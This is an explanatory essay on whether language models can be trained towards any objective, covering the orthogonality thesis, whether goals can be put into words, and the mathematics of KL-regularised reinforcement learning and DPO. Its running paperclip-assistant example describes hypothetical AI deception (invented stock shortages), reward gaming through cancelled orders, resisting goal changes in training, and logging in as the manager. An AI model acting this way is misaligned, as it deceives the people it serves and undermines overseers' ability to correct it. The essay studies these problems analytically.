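# Can language-trained AI models be fitted to any objective?

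## The claim and what it rests on

A language model is a large neural network trained on a vast quantity of human writing to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers then trained further. Developers also use language models to build agents, which work on a task over many steps by writing messages to people and commands to other software. What an agent works towards depends on its training, which developers choose. Could they train one to work towards anything, however odd or harmful?

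One argument that language-trained AI models can be fitted to any objective rests on the nature of language. People use the same English to write recipes and ransom notes, so a machine that works through English should be open to any purpose that English can express. The premise, which we can call the content-agnosticism of language, is that language places no limit on what people can say in it and so favours no content or purpose over another. The opposing argument starts from how words come to have meaning and concludes that an agent that uses them cannot serve every end.

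### The argument in four steps

The steps below reconstruct the argument for "any objective" from the work of several authors, since no founding text sets it out in full. Its parts appear in separate work on the goals of possible minds, on agents that act only through text, and on how language models learn.

1. Language can carry any content.
2. So every objective, and every plan that serves it, has a statement in words.
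3. Developers can take a model that commands language and train it further on any score.
4. So developers can fit a language agent to any objective.

Content-agnosticism conflates having no limit on what can be said with having no preference about what is said. A sentence may be good English and still be one that a given speaker or model would hardly ever produce. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) considers how a language model would complete "Killing innocent people is". English allows "OK" as readily as "evil", but writers rarely endorse murder in print, so a model trained on their work will put nearly all its probability on condemnations. Step 2 is also uncertain because some objectives may be hard to express in language, and how far step 3 reaches depends on the mathematics of training on a reward.

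Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagined an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can affect. A more limited example is a paperclip assistant that acts only by sending messages to a manager and is rewarded in training for the number of paperclips the manager orders. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, used the term "language agent" for systems of this kind, which act only through text communication with a human. (The term now also covers agents that issue commands to tools.) They judged such agents arguably safer than machines that act physically, but noted that a clever enough one might persuade its human gatekeeper to give it more ways to act. Even routine paperclip orders depend on the manager understanding the assistant's messages.

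### From predicting text to raising a score

A neural network learns by adjustment. It holds a very large number of numerical weights, a loss function measures how badly it does at some task, and an algorithm nudges the weights, example after example, in whatever direction lowers the loss. In the first stage of training, as Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it, the task is to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model computes

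$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A model that gives "be" a probability of 0.9 after "To be or not to" incurs a loss of about 0.1; a model that gives it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. After a great deal of this, often on trillions of words, the result is a base model, which continues text very well but does not reliably follow instructions.

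This loss doesn't refer to paperclips or to any state of the world outside the text, but the text comes from people who care about such things. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next word can infer and represent properties of the agent likely to have written the preceding words. Given the first half of a paperclip salesman's letter, a model predicts the second half better if it has inferred what the salesman wants. Given a customer's complaint about having too many paperclips, it will continue the complaint. A base model can therefore write in pursuit of many different goals without being fixed to any of them, and further training builds on this ability.

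Fine-tuning on examples keeps the prediction task but changes the training text. Developers collect prompts paired with the responses they want, and the model learns to continue prompts with similar responses. For the assistant, they might use old correspondence with a manager who later placed large orders. The model would learn to write like the people who got those orders, but the loss would still measure only how well it predicts their words.

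In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text and receives a number for it, called the reward. The algorithm then changes the weights so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Chatbot makers often have human raters compare answers, train a second model to predict the raters' judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. For the assistant, the reward is the number of paperclips ordered, and nobody has to know beforehand what a good message looks like. Whatever precedes large orders becomes more frequent, whether it is flattery, sound advice about stock levels or a lie about a coming shortage. Step 3 is plausible mainly because the algorithm runs the same way whatever the reward measures.

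The count of orders is the assistant's *objective*, the score that training raises. (Where training uses a loss, the objective is what it lowers.) The assistant's *goal* is what the trained system in fact steers towards, including in situations unlike its training. Suppose that during training the manager always orders when she hears that stock is low. An assistant that steers towards orders and one that steers towards reporting low stock would send her the same messages and get the same reward. They would behave differently only when a new manager arrived who orders when prices fall. Kenton and colleagues, using terms from earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, write that a trained model may itself be an optimiser, and that outside its training conditions it may optimise something other than the objective it was trained on. They add that asking the system what it is trying to do would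 not settle the matter, because nobody would know whether to trust the answer.

Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. It mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. People usually commit it when they belittle language models, but it is just as wrong to infer a model's goals from its reward. For example, rewarding a model for paperclip orders does not show that training has made it seek them.

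### Four things "fitted" may mean

The claim that developers have fitted the assistant to paperclip orders may mean that the assistant can *state* the objective, *scores* well on it in training, *pursues* it in new situations, or *keeps* it under pressure. The argument supports some of these meanings much more strongly than others.

A model can state an objective, and plan for it, without adopting it. On Heylighen's account, a model asked to design a system for maximum paperclip production will combine what it has absorbed about materials and machinery into a plan. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a small trial in which a language model was given the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. The model's response included the caveat that this goal should not be pursued regardless of the consequences, and weighed it against saving lives and preventing suffering.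 If steps 1 and 2 hold, a sufficiently capable model can state any objective, and this does not require step 3.

Step 3 concerns fitting in the sense of scoring well. An assistant fitted in this sense gets many orders from the managers it trains with, and the developers can see the result on a chart, though they may dislike how the assistant achieved it. Kenton and colleagues discuss *gaming*, in which a system exploits loopholes in the objective its designers supplied. An assistant that persuades the manager to place orders and cancel them the next day would be gaming if cancelled orders count. It would fit the score extremely well, but the designers would have specified the wrong score.

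A model can score highly in training and still fail to pursue the intended objective in new situations. In the standard example, described in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a simple agent trained on a game with keys and chests may acquire the goal of collecting keys and keep collecting them at the expense of opening chests. The paper plays down the example on the grounds that any current language model can explain why this would be a mistake, and that many of the known cases rely on very simple systems. The second point is a fair comment on the evidence. The first is weaker, because a model that can explain a mistake may still make it. A paperclip assistant could write a good essay on the case against overstocking and then send the manager another message about a coming shortage.

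Keeping a goal under pressure means holding to it when the manager argues back, when a user gives contrary instructions or when developers try to train it away. Bostrom gives a reason to expect this of capable agents. An agent will do more for its present goal if it still has that goal in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to it. He also lists exceptions, including an agent that changes its goals so that others can see it is trustworthy and will strike bargains with it, which would fit the assistant's circumstances well. This reasoning assumes an agent that already has a final goal and can foresee the effects of losing it. Language models may not meet these conditions. Millière and Buckner report the philosopher Patrick Butlin's view that many agents built on language models adjust their behaviour to reach goals, but that most take those goals from their designers and lack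 the coherent, integrated set that desires in a fuller sense would require.

Step 4 is thus ambiguous. It follows more or less directly from step 3 if it is a claim about scoring. If it is a claim about pursuing or keeping, it needs a premise about how training turns objectives into goals, which none of the four steps provides.

### Why the orthogonality thesis does not fill the gap

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is about minds in general, looks like the missing premise. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends, so an agent may be highly intelligent in this sense and still have aims that strike everyone as senseless or wicked. He allows for some weak constraints. A very unintelligent system could not hold a very complex goal,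 and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work to which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was a leading contributor, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, for any tractable goal there is some possible agent that optimises it. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own workings, because pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. In the supporting thought experiment, aliens offer humanity a fortune for every paperclip. People could plan for paperclips without any special difficulty, and they would still remember to grow food. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason at least as well. The strong form excludes goals that nobody could work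 towards for any payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

Under both forms of the thesis, for every goal, within limits, there is some possible agent of some design that pursues it. Step 4 is the claim that a single design is enough: for every objective, some run of training a neural network on human text and then on a score produces an agent that pursues it. Someone can consistently accept the thesis and reject step 4. Even the strong form, which denies any extra difficulty in the agent's thinking, leaves open how hard it is for a developer to create that agent. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice.

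The Arbital entry also states that the thesis does not cover every architecture or every way of constructing agents. One theoretical design, AIXI-tl, can only have goals that are direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and there is no easy way to give it a goal about diamonds out in the world. The entry reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suspects something similar might hold for powerful systems generally, because training can adequately supervise only goals about sense data. The assistant would then be limited to goals about figures in the order log and could not have one about paperclips in a box. The entry lists "value loadability" as a refinement of the thesis. This is the proposition that at least one humanly feasible method of development leaves a free choice of goal. Step 4 in effect amounts to the claim that language-model training is such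 a method, and the orthogonality thesis is not evidence for that claim.

Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* comes closer, since it moves from whether such agents can exist to whether people can build them. Armstrong first narrows the thesis by excluding cripplingly complex goals and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He then argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with more or less any remaining goal. If a design keeps its utility function (a formula that ranks outcomes) in a separate part, they can simply replace the formula. Armstrong grants that neural networks have no such part, so he needs other methods for them. One is a single program containing an employer and an employee. The employer is a simple component that measures progress on the chosen goal and rewards or punishes the employee, which does the thinking.

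This resembles the training of the paperclip assistant, but with an important difference. Armstrong's employer stays inside the finished system, while the assistant's reward stops when training ends. After that, the assistant's conduct depends on whatever goal it picked up during training. Armstrong also points out that a critic of orthogonality has to assert a lot, including that there is some goal that no pattern of reinforcement learning could train an efficient agent to follow. That is hard to show for all possible designs. A critic of step 4 has less to prove, because a single objective that this one method can't reach would refute "any".

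Heylighen denies that the thesis applies to language models at all. He argues that they absorb knowledge and values from the same human texts, and that the values help them pick out the relevant continuation without searching through every possible one. He puts the probability that a model planning a paperclip factory would propose human flesh as raw material at zero, except perhaps for a model that had read the commentaries on Bostrom. Zero is too strong, since these models normally give every continuation some probability, but the argument has force as an account of how a chatbot responds to a prompt. Bostrom remarked in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but a system that starts from human writing may acquire the human-like values first.

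Prompting a model is different from training it, though. Heylighen predicts that a developer who forces a single objective on the model would get a less flexible system, more prone to loopholes, that would face an endless list of obstacles and of strategies against each. In predicting loopholes, Heylighen concedes that the model would fit its score. The endless list is a problem for an agent that has to compare every option. Reinforcement learning shifts the probabilities of a model that already has a sense of what is relevant, so it does not turn the assistant into such an agent. Only experiments on trained models can show whether that sense can survive while the values that came with it fade.

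### Two objections from the theory of meaning

Two further objections accept that minds with strange goals are possible but dispute the role of language in the argument. According to the coordination objection, words mean what they do because senders and receivers keep coordinating on their use, which they have reason to do only while they prefer sufficiently similar outcomes. An assistant whose objective set it against its manager would therefore erode the trust, and eventually the meanings, that its orders depend on.

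According to the shared-practice objection, to mean something by a word is to take part in a community's practice, with its standards for correct use. Learning to use words such as "need" and "promise" would then involve taking on some of the purposes they serve, and training could not remove those purposes without damaging the language.

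## Whether every objective can be put into words

An objective divides outcomes into successes and failures, or ranks them from better to worse. Stating an objective in words means writing a text that determines how the objective classifies or ranks each outcome. Step 2 of the argument is that such a text always exists. Philosophers of language have argued since the 1960s that people can say anything they can mean, but their reasons only partly support step 2, because they were writing about expressing thoughts, not scoring outcomes.

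### Why language seems to have no limits

Language is productive, meaning that speakers can combine a limited stock of words into new sentences that listeners understand. It also has displacement, the capacity to refer to things that are distant, long past or merely possible. People can also use language to say what is false, which is important for describing goals that haven't been achieved. For example, someone who wants to make "The manager has ordered a million paperclips" true needs a way to describe that outcome while the sentence is still false.

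John Searle's principle of expressibility, from *Speech Acts* (1969), holds that whatever can be meant can be said. Navarro-Reyes (2009), in *Can We Say What We Mean?*, explains that Searle meant this in principle. A speaker or her language may lack the right expression, but she can learn more or people can extend the language. The principle is very hard to refute by example, because a critic who claims that nobody could express a certain meaning has to indicate which meaning it is, and in doing so expresses it. Navarro-Reyes replies that this makes the principle true by definition at best, which leaves open whether the definitions are any good. A critic can also avoid the problem by proving that inexpressible objectives exist without identifying any, and comparing the number of possible sentences with the number of possible goals gives such a proof.

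In the 1970s the philosopher Jerrold Katz proposed the principle of effability, which holds that every natural language has a sentence to express every proposition. The ability to produce endless sentences would not guarantee this. Katz noted that bees can vary and repeat their dances endlessly but communicate only about where food is. Enos (2022), in *Philosophy and Translatability*, finds surprisingly little positive argument for such a broad claim. Katz appealed to everyday experience, in which speakers almost always find a sentence for their thought and blame themselves when they don't. The linguist Edward Keenan replied that everyone has papers they started and never finished, and asked how Katz could tell that the writers were at fault rather than the language.

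Katz's treatment of missing words is more useful for step 2. He imagined a Pacific islander who studies physics in America and goes home to explain it. The islander has to borrow or invent many terms, but he can use them in sentences with his language's existing grammar. Katz thought this no more made it a new language than modern science made English one. Enos objects that Katz assumes the old grammar can support the new ideas. The objection matters little for most objectives a developer might choose, since she can coin a noun for whatever she wants to count.

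It is harder to state an objective completely than to name it. Enos asks whether any finite sentence captures what a customer wants when they say "Please bring me a veggie burger", since the words do not exclude a burger encased in concrete. Similarly, "Get the manager to order as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether cancelled orders count. The developer can add a clause about cancellations and another about returns, but the list may never end. Searle himself later held that understanding a sentence takes a vast number of presuppositions that speakers never make explicit, which fits poorly with his own principle. *You can say what you think* defends the view that thoughts can generally be put into words, partly by disputing that thoughts are propositions, but this is little help to a developer who needs her sentence to settle every outcome.

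### A channel is not a language

Some of the appeal of step 1 comes from a different subject, the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. It deals with sending a string of symbols through a channel so that it can be reproduced at the other end, whether or not the string means anything. An email system that delivers "please order 500 boxes" has worked if the same letters arrive, and it would deliver 500 random letters equally well.

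In a language, strings stand for things. Suppose a sender reports coin tosses by writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The signal 101 then means heads, tails, heads, and a receiver who uses the same code can reconstruct the tosses. A receiver without the code learns nothing about the coins. A language model can output any sequence of tokens, and in that respect it is a channel. This does not mean that every objective can be stated in tokens, because stating an objective also requires a code that links sequences to outcomes.

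### What translation loses

Linguists can test effability, the principle that every language has a sentence for every proposition, by looking for a sentence that can't be translated into some other language without loss of meaning. A single such sentence would refute the principle. *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning*, an essay on the Skywritings blog, claims that nobody has produced one, but Keenan thought that he had produced several.

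One of them, which Enos discusses at length, concerns the English sentence "The table under which John put the basket was damaged". Malagasy grammar doesn't allow the preposition in this kind of clause. The natural translation means "the table where John put the basket", which also applies if the basket was on top. A translator can restore the position with two statements, that John put the basket under some table and that this table was damaged. Keenan rejected this as well, because the English sentence assumes that John put the basket under a table, while the paraphrase asserts it. If John did no such thing, the paraphrase is false, but a listener would object to the English sentence by questioning its assumption.

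Keenan concluded that people can express anything they can think, but only precisely enough for efficient communication. Enos considers the consequences severe for Katz's exact formulation. He adds that Malagasy and English, as they stand, pass the test if a translation may move material between a sentence's assertions and its presuppositions.

That shift does not change the objective, because an agent rewarded for making Keenan's sentence true would be rewarded in the same situations under the paraphrase. A loss of truth conditions would be more serious, and Enos reports a case. The linguist Amy Rose Deal found in fieldwork that Nez Perce, a language of the American Northwest, has no equivalent of *must*, so some English sentences have no counterpart that is true in the same circumstances. Deal later accepted a version of universal translatability. Even if her earlier conclusion was right,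 it shows that one language cannot express something that another can, and a developer can choose which language to write in.

### Facts and contents without words

However, all human languages might share a limit on what they can represent. Hofweber, in *ideal language*, calls a language ideal for metaphysics if it can represent all the facts in that domain, even if it has other faults. By the same standard, a language would be ideal for objectives only if it could represent every fact an objective might depend on.

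*The unthinkable and the ineffable* (Pruss, 2025) shows that any fact a person can single out in thought at an identifiable time can be given a sentence. If Alice is thinking of exactly one fact at this moment, her friends can stipulate that the sentence "Xyzzies" expresses that fact. But there might be a fact that a person can think of only together with two others, with no way to separate it from them. Nobody could then assign a sentence to that fact alone.

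Developers could also use Pruss's trick by defining "xyzzy" as whatever number a certain program computes. "Maximise xyzzy" would then state an objective in acceptable English. A manager could repeat that statement but would not know what the assistant was trying to achieve, because the statement identifies the objective without describing it.

AI systems may often identify factors that no English word or phrase describes. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where lifespans are falling for no apparent reason. They feed medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic logs into a data-mining system, which identifies a crucial factor shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might just be an unnamed disease, but it might also cut across "disease", "violence" and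 every other human category, so that no English word or phrase matches it.

Cappelen and Dever think communication would still be possible. In what they call bridging, people might find a content of their own that overlaps with the system's or plays a similar role. Or people might adopt the alien content through deference, by introducing a word such as "gloobish" for whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes. Their harder case is a map-making system that keeps redesigning its own methods until its maps contain nothing like names or predicates.

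Eklund's *AI and Alien Languages* distinguishes possibilities that such examples mix together. Some alien predicates are merely odd, like the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Even the oddest of these, which people might never manage to learn, are still predicates. A stranger language would have no predicates or names, and an even stranger one would have no sentences that are true or false. Eklund believes such languages are possible, with complications.

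The oddest predicates cause the least trouble for objectives. Anyone who can watch the red light can follow the instruction "Reduce the number of gloobish patients." A content that is neither true nor false could be an objective only if it distinguished better outcomes from worse, so one that didn't would not be an example of an objective that people can't put into words. Alien content is therefore a problem mainly for people who want to know what a system represents, and much less for developers who want to give it an objective.

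### Counting goals and sentences

There is a more decisive objection to "every objective", and it needs no exotic minds. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and messages of 1,000 tokens, roughly a page and a half of English. The number of possible messages, nearly all of them gibberish, is

$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}699}.$$

Now take 20,000 possible outcomes and consider only all-or-nothing goals, which accept some outcomes and reject the rest. Each outcome can go either way, so the number of goals is

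$$2^{20{,}000} \approx 4 \times 10^{6{,}020}.$$

If each message states at most one goal, messages of this length can state fewer than one goal in $10^{1{,}321}$. Shorter messages add almost nothing to the total. A better language would not raise this limit, because redefining words changes which goals have a message without increasing the number of messages. The fraction would be even smaller if goals could rank outcomes instead of just accepting or rejecting them.

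Twenty thousand outcomes is a small number, since the paperclip manager already has 32,768 possible order histories if it decides whether to order on each of 15 days. The gap closes if messages can be longer. One token can encode the answers to about 15.6 yes-or-no questions, so 1,282 tokens are enough to give a verdict on each of the 20,000 outcomes. But the number of histories doubles with each additional day. Over 30 days it passes a billion, and a typical all-or-nothing goal then takes about 69 million tokens to state.

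If there are infinitely many outcomes, some goals cannot be stated in finitely many words. Enos makes a parallel objection to Katz, that the sentences of a language form an endless list but there are more facts about the real numbers than any list can hold. Katz answered that effability means every proposition has a sentence, and that propositions are the meanings of sentences, not facts. Enos notes the odd result that some facts about which numbers are larger would be unthinkable even in principle. A similar answer would make step 2 true, but only by defining objectives to exclude any goal that cannot be stated.

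Almost all of these unstatable goals are worthless, however, because nobody wants them. A typical one accepts half of the order histories and rejects the other half, with no pattern to the split, so it can be specified only by listing the histories it accepts. Nobody could score an agent on it without that list.

One reply is that any objective someone can compute has a finite description. If a developer's program takes a record of what happened and returns a score, the program's text is a finite description of the objective. This is true even if there are infinitely many possible records, because one short rule, such as "count the orders", can cover them all. The reply is correct, so step 2 holds if it is restricted to objectives that a developer could score with a program.

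A written description of the objective may be useless to a reader, though. Suppose the score comes from a second neural network that developers trained on human ratings. If that network has a billion weights of 16 bits each, writing them out would take about a billion tokens, and someone who read them all would still not know what sort of letter would score highly.

The count also bears on the second half of content-agnosticism, the claim that language favours no content over another. Any system with more contents to express than short messages must use long messages for some of them. Morse code uses a single dot for E because E is common in English. English has short words for what its speakers often discuss, so "more paperclips" takes two words and a patternless goal takes millions. Language therefore does favour some goals, in that it can state them briefly. But how briefly a goal can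 be stated has little to do with whether it is decent. "Deceive the manager" is as short as "inform the manager", so this bias does not support a critic's hope that language itself will exclude harmful objectives.

### Whether one sentence states one goal

Even when an objective can be put into words, those words may not state the same goal for every agent given them. The orthogonality thesis assumes that a goal can stay the same while intelligence varies. A critique from semiotics, the study of signs, rejects this. On this view, an agent's goal is a sign inside the agent for the state of the world it is trying to reach. A sign gets its meaning from its contrasts and connections with the agent's other signs, so the goal's meaning changes as the agent learns more and the connections multiply.

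A simple program that has learned to find yellow cheese in a video-game maze may head for other yellow objects in a new maze where the cheese is white. A superintelligent program might work out that the maze belongs to a game run by people, and try to get them to restore the old version. The simple program's world is only the maze, but the superintelligent one would understand the cheese as a digital object in a much larger world. The semiotic critique concludes that very intelligent agents cannot have very simple goals. It adds that agents that learn about the world through human language will tend to pick up some human purposes with it, though it allows for exceptions.

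The natural reply is that an outside observer can describe both programs as "trying to get yellow cheese", even though one has a far richer conception of cheese. People who worry about what a machine will do need descriptions of this sort, however many connections the machine has inside it. But any behaviour fits many possible goals, so the observer needs assumptions about what agents are like before she can settle on one.

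This reply works only for cases that the sentence stating the goal settles. Suppose two assistants both aim to maximise the number of paperclips the manager orders, but one knows much more than the other. If the better-informed assistant learns that the firm buys most of its supplies in March, it changes its plan but keeps its goal. If it learns that it could log in as the manager and place orders itself, the sentence does not settle whether those orders would count as the manager's. Two assistants that agreed on every earlier case could disagree on this one. The observer can hold the description fixed only for the cases it covers, and learning keeps turning up others. The semiotic critique is right about this, but its conclusion about human purposes does not follow, because an assistant could resolve every doubtful case in favour of more paperclips.

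The obliqueness thesis rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the idea that all goals converge as intelligence grows. It holds that agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay the same.

One argument for it is that beliefs and values can trade places. On the standard model, an agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w),$$

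where $P(w)$ is the probability it gives to the world being $w$, and $U(a,w)$ is how much it values the result of $a$ in that world. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that the manager's budget is loose or tight, and cares only about the number of orders. Letter A brings ten orders if the budget is loose and none if it is tight. Letter B brings eight if it is tight and none if it is loose. The expected values are 5 and 4, so it sends A. A second assistant gives a loose budget a probability of two thirds but values orders from a loose budget half as much. Its expected values are about 3.3 and 2.7, in the same ratio, and it also sends A. The two would agree on every choice of this kind, because the extra probability and the reduced value always cancel. "It wants orders" is then one of several accounts that fit the behaviour equally well.

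Another argument is that people state goals in terms of what they think exists, and more intelligent agents revise their view of what exists. The category "paperclip", natural to an office worker, is awkward for an agent that describes the world using fundamental physics. Such an agent would have to translate its old goal into its new concepts, and nobody has a satisfactory general method for doing that.

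These arguments are informal, and the one about trading beliefs for values shows a limit on what observers can infer more than a change in the agent. The one about concepts is stronger but easy to exaggerate, since physicists know that paperclips are mostly empty space and still have no trouble counting them. A shift in concepts matters when the old word leaves cases open, as with the manager's login. On that reading, obliqueness is a good reason to doubt that a sentence fixes a goal permanently, but not to expect the goal to drift towards anything humane.

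### From saying to training

Whether people can state an objective is a separate question from whether developers can train a model on it. Step 4 would therefore not follow even if every objective could be stated perfectly, and it would not fail merely because some could not.

Developers can train a model on a reward that nobody has put into words. For example, raters can compare pairs of letters written by the assistant and pick the one they would trust more in each pair. Their choices are enough for training, even if they can't explain them. A written standard is often convenient, such as when developers ask another model to grade the letters, but training only requires a numerical score.

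Conversely, "Send the messages that will lead to the most paperclips in a thousand years" is clear English, but nobody can compute the score in time to train on it. Even a score that can be computed in time isn't always enough. Suppose the assistant must open each message with the two prime factors of a new 2,000-digit number, which the developers made by multiplying two very large primes. The task fits in a sentence, and a computer can check an answer almost instantly by multiplying the factors. But nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find them, so virtually every attempt would score zero, and the assistant would have no successes to learn from.

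## What training on a reward can and cannot reach

Step 3 of the argument is that developers can take a model that can use language and train it further on any score. This could fail in three ways. No setting of the network's weights may produce the behaviour the objective requires. Training may never find such a setting, even if one exists. Or the developers may have no way to compute the score.

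### What a network can represent

A *policy* is a rule for choosing outputs. A language model's policy gives a probability to every possible reply to every prompt, and training changes the policy by changing the weights. A network of a given size has too few possible settings to represent every policy, just as there are too few sentences to state every goal. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are $2^{125\text{ trillion}}$ rules that answer yes or no to every three-token prompt. Nearly all the rules the network can't represent are patternless and nobody would want them, as with the goals that nobody can state.

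Limits on computation matter more. A policy that solved the 2,000-digit factoring task every time would score perfectly, but nobody knows whether a network of practical size could compute it. The paperclip assistant doesn't have this problem, because a base model can already write both an honest stock report and a lie about a coming shortage. An assistant that always lies differs from the base model only in how often it writes each.

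Levine, in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, written soon after ChatGPT's release, argues that a language model supplies knowledge of how people behave and that reinforcement learning can supply the purpose. He describes agents that ask questions to work out which picture another speaker has in mind. His team trained three of them on the same conversations with different rewards. One agent earned reward for guessing the picture, another also lost reward whenever its question got a yes or a no, and the third lost reward for any uninformative answer. The penalties depended on what the other speaker said, so the agents had to learn which questions get fuller answers. Levine concedes that the task is not especially hard, but the method is the one in step 3, where the developer keeps the model and the data and changes the reward.

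### The policy that a reward picks out

If training only maximised the average reward, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, or on the few that tied for the top score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and cite work on translation, summarisation and dialogue in which models trained this way became repetitive and less fluent.

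The usual remedy is to charge the model for departing from the base model, which also acts as a brake on language drift. (In practice the comparison is often with a model that has already had some fine-tuning.) For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the base model gives to reply $y$, $\pi(y)$ the probability that the new policy gives it, and $r(y)$ its reward. Training then tries to maximise

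$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the base model. It is calculated by dividing each reply's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base model, then averaging the logarithms of these ratios over the replies that the new policy writes. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if the new policy often writes things that the base model hardly ever wrote. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

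A little algebra gives the best policy. Since $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The quantities $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not add up to one, so divide them by their total, $Z$, to turn them into a policy:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

With $D$ standing for divergence, the objective becomes

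$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. Divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best choice is $\pi^*$. Under $\pi^*$, the probability of each reply is its old probability times $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

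Suppose the paperclip manager asks the model about stock levels and places an order only if it reports a shortage. The base model nearly always gives an honest estimate, sometimes exaggerates, and one time in a thousand invents a shortage. Only the invented shortage gets the reward of 1.

| Reply | Reward | Base model | Best policy, β = 0.1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest estimate | 0 | 0.900 | 0.039 | 0.894 |
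| Exaggeration | 0 | 0.099 | 0.004 | 0.098 |
| Invented shortage | 1 | 0.001 | 0.957 | 0.007 |

With β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the weight of the lie by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the assistant usually lies. With β = 0.5, it multiplies the weight by only $e^2$, about 7.4, and the assistant stays almost as honest as it was. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a reward of 10 with β = 1 has the same effect as a reward of 1 with β = 0.1.

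Honest estimates remain about nine times as common as exaggerations in every column, because the reward doesn't distinguish between them. The base model's habits persist wherever they don't affect the reward. An assistant that had learned to lie about shortages would probably still write its lies in the polite style of an office letter, unless rudeness increased paperclip sales.

If the base model invented a shortage only once in a billion replies, β = 0.1 would raise the probability to only about 0.00002. But the developer chooses β, and reducing it to 0.04 would raise the probability to about 0.986. Under the formula, any reply with a non-zero starting probability can become dominant if its reward is large enough compared with β.

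A language agent writes many messages and gets replies in between. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same formula for whole trajectories, which are complete records of what happened over many steps. The proof finds the best distribution over trajectories, but an agent may not control all of that distribution, so the formula is exact only when nothing outside the agent is random. The assistant, for example, can change how often it sends each letter, but not how often the manager is in a good mood when she reads it.

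### Every reward has a policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy. With the prompt $x$ now written out,

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt. For the assistant that invents shortages with probability 0.957 when β = 0.1, the first term is about 0.69 for the reply that invents a shortage and about −0.31 for each of the other replies. These values differ by exactly 1, as the original rewards did.

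Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. If the manager places a standing order every Monday whatever the assistant writes, every Monday letter earns the same bonus, and the bonus gives no reason to prefer one letter to another. Their theorem is that each class of equivalent rewards corresponds to exactly one policy, provided that β is positive and the base model gives every reply some probability. Language models normally meet this second condition, because the function they use to compute probabilities never returns exactly zero. (Developers often discard the least likely tokens when they sample from a model, and then some replies do have no chance.)

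This theorem is the strongest formal support for the claim that developers can fit a language model to any objective. It applies even to rewards that are cruel, pointless or at odds with the purposes of the people who wrote the training text. Any score a developer can assign to replies has a best policy, whether that policy is an honest assistant or a dishonest one.

But the theorem is not enough to establish step 3. It allows any assignment of probabilities to replies, whereas Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. The theorem also doesn't show that training will reach that policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* shows that training can fall short even on an easy task. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Their method skips the separate reward model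 and directly makes preferred replies more likely than rejected ones. For a given divergence from the starting model, it earned more reward than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods aim at the same best policy, so PPO must have fallen short of it.

### Why unsampled replies go unreinforced

Training approaches the best policy by trial and error. In GRPO, an algorithm many developers use to train reasoning models, the model writes a group of replies to the same prompt and receives a reward for each. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes replies with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

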